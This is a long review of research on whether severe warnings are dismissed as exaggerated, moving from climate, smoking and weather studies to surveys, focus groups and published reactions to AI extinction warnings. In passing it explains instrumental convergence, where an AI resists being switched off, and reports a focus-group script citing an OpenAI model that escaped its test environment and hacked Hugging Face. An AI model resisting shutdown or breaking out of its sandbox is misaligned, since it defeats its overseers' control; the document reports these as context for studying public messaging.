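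Many people believe that the world is basically fair. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that people may deny a catastrophe that kills the innocent in order to protect this belief. In their first experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 Berkeley undergraduates reported how far they thought the world was just and how sceptical they were about global warming. Later, half the students read a news article that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that opened with the same facts but ended with possible technical solutions. The dire ending made students more sceptical, especially those who believed most strongly in a just world.

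In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it is not, then watched a video that showed global warming as a threat to children. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about a just world were afterwards more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) concluded that less dire messages could be more effective.

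Both samples were small. In the first experiment, the hopeful article was less dire, but it also told readers that something could be done. Fear appeals generally work better with that kind of assurance, so the students may have been responding to the apocalyptic article's lack of solutions rather than its severity. An article with both the apocalyptic consequences and the solutions would have helped to separate these effects.

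A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences. None of the 11 reduced average belief in climate change, which is evidence against the idea that dire messages generally make people sceptical. The gloomy message increased willingness to share information on social media by 12.1 percent compared with the control passage, more than any other message or exercise did. But it reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

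It also seemed to reduce tree planting. Participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page. Gloom may have had little to do with the drop, because the exercises that lowered tree planting also took the longest, and people may have run out of time. The post that participants agreed to share was a tip about eating less meat and dairy, so the increase in sharing does not show that they would have repeated the gloomy account to their friends.

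People who already believed in climate change and people who doubted it reacted differently to the same severe message, as the earlier reasoning about mixed audiences suggests. The average participant scored 85.7 out of 100 for belief in climate change, so the overall results come from an audience that largely believed in it already. Academics who forecast the effects on the American participants predicted tree planting no better than a simple rule, such as guessing that nothing would work. Speakers who feel sure that a blunt or gentle message will move an audience to act may be relying on intuitions that are no more accurate.

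### Asking people whether a message exaggerates

Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports a 2010 Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans said concerns about global warming were exaggerated, up from 31 percent in 1997. In the same poll, 19 percent thought global warming would never happen, so at least 29 percent thought the concerns were exaggerated without denying that warming would happen at some point.

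After decades of warnings, nearly half of respondents agreed with the charge. But Gallup asked about global warming claims in general, some of which really were exaggerated, and a respondent might have had in mind a scientific report or a disaster film. The poll also did not establish whether the 48 percent understood how bad the warming would be, which a test of the argument about wording would need to do.

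Research on cigarette packets comes closer to what is needed. Marissa Hall and colleagues (2017) developed a short scale of resistance to health warnings, on which smokers rate whether a warning annoys them, whether it is trying to manipulate them, and whether the health effect it describes is overblown. They used it in a trial of 2,149 American smokers, whose packets carried either pictures of the damage from smoking or the usual text warnings for four weeks. Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016) had already published the trial's main results.

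The pictures provoked more resistance than the text, but they also worked better. During the trial, 40 percent of the smokers who got pictures tried to quit, compared with 34 percent of those who got text. This is good evidence that more severe warnings can draw more complaints and still have more effect on the same audience. But the resistance scale mixes annoyance and suspicion with exaggeration, so a higher score doesn't show how many smokers thought the pictures were overblown. Smokers also have a personal reason to resist, unlike someone hearing about a distant dam.

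### What false alarms cost

As Hurricane Ike approached the Texas coast in September 2008, forecasters warned that anyone who stayed in a small house near the water faced "certain death". LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that 40 percent of residents ignored orders to leave. He treats this as a failure of decision-making, which it largely was. But most of the people who stayed survived, so "certain" was an exaggeration, and the survivors had some reason to discount the next such warning.

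LeClerc and his supervisor, Susan Joslyn, measured this cry-wolf effect in a laboratory experiment, described in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, after seeing a temperature forecast and advice from a computer aid. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. The researchers varied how often the aid recommended salting on nights that did not freeze.

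In an experiment with 354 people, described in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), participants who had more false alarms followed the advice less. The effect was moderate, and slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of freezing helped more. They trusted the advice more, followed it more often and made better decisions. This makes sense, because a 30 percent chance of ice means that seven nights in ten should have none, so one warm night does not show that the forecast was wrong. However, the participants played many quick rounds of a game for small stakes, and nobody in it could get hurt.

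Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) looked for the same effect in deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms, adjusting for other differences between the storms and the places they hit. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. This would be a large cry-wolf effect, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not adjust for, and casualty figures don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

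About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, most thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. The actual false-alarm rate in respondents' counties did not predict whether they reported taking shelter. People may misremember what they did, or report what they think they should have done, so the survey results do not refute the casualty figures. The cry-wolf effect seems real in laboratory experiments, but its size outside the laboratory is uncertain.

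The effect also occurs outside weather forecasting. Barbara Kahn and Mary Frances Luce (2003) asked women having mammograms to imagine a false positive result. These women then trusted the test less and were more likely to say they would delay the next one. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that people who had received poor forecasts still trusted them less after the forecasts improved.

Warnings of rare catastrophes face a further difficulty because people learn about odds partly from their own experience. LeClerc describes experiments in which people who experience a series of outcomes treat a rare event as less likely than people who read its probability do. This is partly because people may never encounter the event. Someone who lives for 30 years beside a river with a 1 percent chance of a disastrous flood each year has about a 74 percent chance of never seeing one. Those years without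 a flood can make a warning less believable, even if nobody has ever raised a false alarm.

### What admitting uncertainty costs

Speakers often leave out their doubts because they fear losing their audience's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that the true value could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but the range only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source. The vaguer sentence reduced trust somewhat more.

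These uncertainties concerned present facts that statisticians had already measured. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) studied uncertainty about the future by showing a representative sample of Americans scientists' predictions of sea-level rise. Adding both a best case and a worst case to the prediction increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of what they had written, but adding only the worst case did not. The benefit disappeared when the scientists also acknowledged that nobody could measure the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

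Sandman's advice to be both scary and tentative therefore has some experimental support, at least when the speaker can put bounds on the uncertainty. It is less clear that the advice works when nobody knows those bounds, as is often true of an unprecedented event. Admitting this may be more honest but may not make people trust the speaker more.

### Whether people can feel large numbers

The American psychologist Paul Slovic has spent much of his career studying what he calls psychic numbing, the indifference to large death tolls that Koestler had complained of in 1944. In an experiment by Slovic, David Fetherstonhaugh and other colleagues (1997), people valued a clean-water programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

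Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to a charity for hungry children in Africa. People who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. If this is typical, a speaker who adds statistics about the full scale of a disaster to a moving story may weaken the response.

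The advantage that Small and her co-authors found for a single girl may not be typical. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined the experiments on identified victims and found a very small average effect, a correlation of about 0.05. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated parts of Small's study with 1,004 people and found no advantage for the girl. The finding that people respond less than proportionately to rising death tolls is better supported, because it appears in several kinds of experiment, not only those on donations.

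Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara (2009) proposed that people are numb to large death tolls partly because they judge each toll by comparing it with others they remember from the news. This resembles Premise 4 of the argument, that hearers judge a warning against ordinary experience. Small tolls are far more common than large ones, so an increase from 10 deaths to 1,000 passes many remembered tolls, while an increase from 100,000 to 10 million passes very few. When Olivola and Sagara changed the tolls that people saw during an experiment, they also changed how those people chose between risks to life. If they are right, a speaker could reduce the numbness by supplying better comparisons, although no remembered toll is large enough to compare with the death of everyone.

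Even when people understand that everyone would die, they may not see what makes this worse than a slightly smaller disaster. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people in Britain and the United States to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome. But most also saw a bigger difference between peace and losing 80 percent than between losing 80 percent and losing everybody, apparently because they were thinking of the people who would die and not of the generations who would never live. Most people changed their answer when the researchers added a few sentences about a very good long-term future that extinction would prevent, without describing any deaths graphically. Philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters, so the first answer was not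 simply a mistake.

Wording can also change responses when the facts stay the same. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which LeClerc also describes, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 of them, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble on saving everyone. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22 percent chose it. Both descriptions are accurate, but a critic could call the second alarmist, and someone worried about complacency could call the first too soothing. A speaker therefore cannot avoid the dispute just by sticking to the facts.

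Most of these experiments measure feelings or choices, not whether people understood how bad the outcome would be. Nobody can grieve a million times as much for a million deaths as for one, so no description of a catastrophe could produce grief in proportion to the deaths, whether it came before or after the event. By that standard, historians of the Second World War failed as much as Karski did. People can know that one disaster would be a thousand times as deadly as another, and vote or spend accordingly, without feeling it a thousand times as strongly. Slovic has argued that people need laws and deliberate reasoning because feelings are unreliable guides to mass suffering.

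### From smoking and storms to an unprecedented event

The experiments support the weak claim that someone will always object, though few would have doubted it. They do not establish the majority claim for any audience. For familiar dangers they are some evidence against it, since audiences generally move towards what severe messages recommend, and even on the well-worn subject of global warming slightly less than half alleged exaggeration. The experiments do not refute the impossibility claim either, because researchers can find a counterexample only if they ask people about both severity and exaggeration.

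Such a test would not be expensive. Researchers could show one warning to 400 members of the intended audience, ask them to place the outcome among disasters they know, and ask whether the message exaggerated. If 30 percent said it did, the figure for the whole audience would probably be between about 25 and 35 percent, well short of a majority. The researchers would also have to check that most of the 400 placed the outcome roughly where it belonged. Trying ten wordings would improve the chance of finding a counterexample, but the researchers should retest the most successful one in case it did well by luck.

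Success with warnings about smoking or storms would still be weak evidence about warnings of an unprecedented event. Smokers often know someone who died of cancer, so they can check a warning against experience, and they can protect themselves by quitting. An individual can do little about a worldwide catastrophe except support a policy, which makes it harder for a speaker to assure people that they can act effectively. Such assurances roughly doubled the average effect of fear appeals. The closest category that Tannenbaum and colleagues examined, messages about the environment and society, had an average effect of 0.24. This is similar to the other categories, but the estimate comes from only 13 samples, and its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.45.

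False alarms may also work differently for warnings of catastrophe. In the salting game some nights did freeze, so people could regain trust in the aid when it was right. Someone who warns of human extinction cannot regain trust that way and has to rely on smaller predictions that people can check beforehand. On the other hand, people who have lived through dozens of failed tornado warnings have learned about tornado warnings in particular, and it is not obvious that they will trust a virologist less as a result.

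In nearly all of these experiments, people also received the message without the objections that usually accompany a public warning. An experiment that added a hostile reply and measured how much of the message's effect remained would better show what happens when a minister or scientist gives a warning on television.

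## Studies of messages about AI risk

People who read or hear that AI could wipe out humanity generally become slightly more worried about it, and researchers have found little sign that the message backfires. But warnings of extinction seem less effective than warnings about jobs or children at getting people to act. It is much less clear whether audiences think such warnings are exaggerated, because researchers have rarely asked them about a particular warning.

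### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The editors wanted people to discuss the risks AI poses today instead. Critics who agree often add that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as biased software and misinformation.

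*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times, so the tone was much the same across topics.

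The extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 people moving up one point while the rest stay the same. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero after correcting for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably have passed the usual statistical test by chance.

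The evidence that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms was mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, as the critics would expect. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11. Neither result was statistically significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for individual readers. Distraction could still happen through news coverage, since an editor who runs a story about extinction has less room for one about biased software.

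When Hoes announced the results online, she called the extinction warnings "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected to the phrase but pointed out that any bias it revealed would have worked against her finding.

The researchers also asked how significant the impact of each outcome would be if it occurred, which is close to asking about severity. In the third experiment, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. It is more likely that they rated everything highly and had little room left on the scale than that they thought extinction was no worse than misinformation. Someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate human extinction only one point higher. Either way, the ratings don't show that people had a roughly correct idea of how bad extinction would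 be. None of the 19 outcome measures the researchers list covers whether people thought the headlines exaggerated.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common objections, and the audience also asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. Afterwards 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

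The change in the median makes the shift look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so a few people moving to the next range can change the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, a difference of about two people, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

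The 96 percent is not representative of Americans, or even of Harvard students, because these people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not tell the researchers to assume that companies would go unimpeded. In a 2023 national YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70 percent of voters agreed with the same sentence about a global priority. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

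Agreement started high, so it had little room to rise, and the people most likely to find the talk sensational probably did not attend. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second. If some of them dropped out because they thought the talk was overblown, the results do not reflect their reaction.

The study also had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about the subject for an hour, or from a wish to please the speaker. The researchers could have had a random half of the audience hear a talk on something else before the second survey. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, at least among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, the probability of all nine changes being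 increases would have been 1 in 512.

It seems that a blunt warning need not repel a willing audience, even when someone objects to it on the spot. But the audience may still have thought that Soares exaggerated. His title allows for no survivors, whereas the average attendee afterwards still gave humanity about a 43 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent can be glad that Soares is raising the alarm and still think he overstates the danger.

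### What experts call overstated

AI experts can hold a similar pair of opinions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. He found that 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The two figures add up to 121 percent, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. But they were judging what people say about AI in general, so their answers do not show what they would think of any particular warning.

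Field suspects that scepticism comes largely from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. One of the ideas he asked about was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. A system that runs a power grid and a system that proves theorems would both fail at their tasks if somebody switched them off, so both might try to prevent it. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of this idea. In his detailed results, however, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

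Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Worry about AI could also be the cause of the familiarity, because worried people have more reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people emailed replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they disagreed far more strongly than other respondents that the risks are overstated.

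Field's survey also included a small experiment on credibility. Each expert read one randomly assigned passage and rated whether its arguments and evidence were plausible and convincing. One passage, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarized the fears about advanced AI. Another, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid near-future scenario involving advanced AI. The third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Russell's passage received the highest ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the experts' opinions hardly changed.

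This is weak evidence that vividness makes no difference. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The passages also differed in author, subject and argument, so even a large effect could have had several causes.

One of the experts complained that a passage contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said that its author had extrapolated naively from a graph. Plainer writing could partly address the first complaint, but not the second.

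### Getting people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners who want the public to demand regulation should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They advise against the extinction message even though they want governments to reduce that risk.

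A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to do something such as sign a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise all rate highly. On average, each person saw each message three or four times.

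Of the six message themes, jobs did best, children came second, and existential risk came last. Most groups in the sample ranked existential risk worst or second worst, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

One theme has to come last in such a test, even if all six persuade people. The researchers did not ask whether people believed the messages, and someone might fully believe the warning about extinction but prefer to sign a petition about children. Three messages are also a small sample of any theme. One message, in which someone says an AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without that message, people picked the mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

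Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate extinction to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. They consider a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though nobody had experienced a full nuclear war. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is correct, the obstacle is the lack of anything to compare the outcome with, as Premise 2 of the argument about wording suggests, rather than the outcome's severity.

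Polls also suggest that people can expect a catastrophe without giving it much priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name AI. They may think extinction is a long way off or that their vote cannot prevent it, or they may have formed the opinion only when a pollster asked.

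The last explanation probably accounts for some of them, because the numbers vary widely from poll to poll. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 53 percent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". In the same poll, 60 percent thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13 percent expected both. Someone can consistently expect both, but some people may say "likely" to whatever a pollster suggests. In 2023 YouGov asked about concern instead of likelihood, and 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. More people were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes.

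### Who gives the warning, and what they can point to

The research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions while they listened to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no sponsor, but the firm was looking for a persuasive case for regulation.

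In the first round, the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw the future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering".

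This is the most direct evidence that a real incident can weaken the charge of sensationalism. Both scripts warned of catastrophe, so the reactions seem to have differed because of what each script offered in support. However, the firm gives no figures. In the second script, the firm also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction and dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber, and either change might have helped. Participants supported the firm's six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

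Conservatives may have been unimpressed by the three executives because they distrust AI companies. In a Gallup survey (2026), only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. But people might take a warning more seriously if it could damage the speaker's own business. Researchers would have to attribute the same warning to different speakers to test this, which none of these studies did.

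In the second round, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and television programmes. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, told 80,000 Hours that when Pew's survey on AI asked people to answer in their own words, a notable share mentioned the same two films. So people who hear a warning about AI may compare it with fiction as well as with ordinary experience. A film helps them picture the danger, but the events in it are made up. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films leave people thinking an AI takeover belongs in the same category as superhero villains.

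### Whether the public thinks AI is overblown

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, is the closest thing to a national poll on exaggeration. Only 21 percent thought people make AI a bigger deal than it is, while 36 percent thought people make it a smaller deal than it is and 36 percent thought people describe it about right. Yam told 80,000 Hours that she reads 17 headlines about AI every day and feels "a little saturated", so she found it notable that the public did not feel the same. People who work on AI may overestimate how tired everyone else is of hearing about it.

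The 21 percent is much lower than the 48 percent who told Gallup in 2010 that concerns about global warming were exaggerated. But Pew Research Center asked about AI as a whole, not about warnings, so people may have had other things in mind. Someone who thinks AI is overblown may be reacting to claims that it will cure every disease, and someone who thinks it deserves more attention may be worried about its effect on schoolwork.

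Americans are wary of AI. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36 percent of voters call AI "a big threat" and another 35 percent call it "concerning". But people who are wary of AI may not accept a warning of extinction. In Gallup's *AI*, 49 percent describe AI as just the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and the same share see it as a new kind of threat. People who see AI as one more technology seem the most likely to call a warning of extinction sensational, though the pollsters did not ask them about this.

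### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have asked the same audience both how bad the outcome described in a warning about AI would be and whether the warning was exaggerated. So nobody has counted the people who understood the severity and did not call the warning exaggerated. Such people could refute the claim that a warning cannot convey severity without being called sensational.

Hoes and Gilardi's results on severity cannot be combined with Field's on exaggeration to fill the gap, because they studied different messages and different people. Even if Hoes and Gilardi had found that few readers thought the extinction headlines exaggerated, the result would have been hard to interpret. Their readers rated the impact of existential risks no higher than that of AI's benefits, so the headlines might have avoided seeming exaggerated only because they had not conveyed the severity of the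 risks.

The experiment described in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) came close to the right design. One group, called the "Doomsday" condition, read a packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. The researchers included this group to check that a single reading session could change people's views of AI at all. They could have tested the argument about wording by adding both questions after the reading. The severity question would need to distinguish between extreme outcomes better than a ten-point scale does, and the comparisons that Schubert, Caviola and Faber used would be a good starting point.

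## How warnings about AI were received, 2023 to 2026

No survey has asked an audience both questions, so the next best evidence is what people published in response to real warnings. These responses show who objected and why, but not how many readers objected, because people who accept a warning seldom write an article to say so. Suppose 900 of 1,000 readers accept a warning and 1 percent of them write about it, while the other 100 reject it and 20 percent of them write. They would produce 9 approving articles and 20 hostile ones, so more than two-thirds of the articles would be hostile even though 90 percent of readers accepted the warning.

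### Five warnings and their critics

The Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement on extinction in May 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a wide range of dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. That July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

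The critics disagreed with one another. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the 2023 statement but wrote soon afterwards, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI threatened extinction. The business news site Quartz pointed to Amodei's commercial interests, as did Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) and the blogger Rod Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Mashable, another news site, complained about science-fiction language in Amodei's January essay, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the essay left the severity unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about extinction, criticised the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but praised the employees' letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

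The objections in the table illustrate the range and are not necessarily the most common ones.

| Warning | Wording | Severity stated | Who objected, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority | Human extinction, with no description or probability | Schneier: AI does not threaten extinction. Lewis: the statement is "apocalyptic" |
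| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | The title | The death of everyone, as the expected result | Barnett and colleagues: weak evidence and no way to test the theory |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | "a serious civilizational challenge" | From mass unemployment to extermination, though "our odds are good" | Mashable: science-fiction language. Quartz: self-promotion. Greenblatt: too unclear about severity |
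| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI may advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it | Loss of control, with no description of what would follow | Opponents who, according to Mowshowitz, ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | "We must slow the pace" | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI improves | Karpf and Trent: commercial self-interest |

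People objected to every warning in the table, including the letter, which does not mention deaths. But the warnings differ in speaker, date and proposed policy as well as wording, so the table cannot show how much of the criticism was due to the wording.

The 2023 statement mentions extinction, but Schneier signed it without taking it as a claim about extinction. He thought it grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Headlines about extinction in The New York Times and on the BBC surprised him. The headlines were fair, since the word is in the statement, and he admitted that he should have focused on it instead of on the comparison. If someone could sign 22 words without noticing how severe an outcome they described, many newspaper readers could have missed it too. The list of signatories is also not a reliable count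 of people who feared extinction.

A commenter on Schneier's post called people scared of AI "Chicken-Littles" and said that the cars they ride in every day are statistically a far bigger risk to their lives. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is about 1 percent, so someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent can consistently ride in cars and fear AI. The commenter assumed that AI is the smaller risk, which was the point in dispute.

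Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* readily saw how severe its warning was. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found it readable but thought its argument fatally flawed. The title leaves no room for doubt, so even a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent can fairly say that it overstates the danger. A title with "might" would have avoided that objection, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the outcome is that uncertain, and they regard bluntness as a form of honesty.

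The employees took the opposite approach in their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz called it masterfully worded. He thought that leaving out "the full nature or scope of the existential threats" allowed people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Some of the 76 personal comments published with the letter do convey the severity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate "to survive". Employees could be blunt in these comments, but people who read only the letter would not learn what they feared.

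Some coverage exaggerated the request despite its careful wording. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) said that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, although they had asked only for the means to do so later. Bloomberg's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) was more accurate, describing a mechanism to set the pace "if needed".

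According to one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI, 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind, and about 4 percent overall. Those who didn't sign may have thought it alarmist or too mild, or may never have seen it.

### Amodei's January essay

Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* to "jolt people awake", but he also asked people discussing AI's risks to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. When public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, he wrote, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, "often through sensationalistic social media accounts". He said they used off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought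 a backlash was bound to follow, and that by 2025 politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities rather than its risks.

Amodei did not call everyone who thinks the risk is high sensationalist, and he acknowledged that many people had thought about the subject soberly for years. Separately from his complaint about sensationalism, he answered the pessimists' main argument, which is that instrumental convergence will lead AI systems to seek power at people's expense. He replied that this is a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. He said it assumes an AI system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers have found that AI models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

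It is right to distinguish sensationalist people from the view that the risk is high, because a careful researcher may think catastrophe more likely than not, and somebody chasing an audience may exaggerate a danger he privately considers small. But Amodei blurred the distinction by attributing the pessimistic argument to "many who adopt the doomerism I described above". A reader could easily conclude that a high estimate is itself a sign of quasi-religious thinking. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was trying to help while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". He also thought the essay treated two unequal sides as equally unreasonable to look like a sensible middle ground.

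Mashable complained that Amodei used the kind of science-fiction language he had criticised. His essay contains plenty of it. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact* and names his section on rogue AI after a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He imagines an AI system concluding that it is playing a video game whose goal is to exterminate humanity. He ends with an appeal to "our spirit and our soul", which is close to religious language. Quartz counted 12 uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

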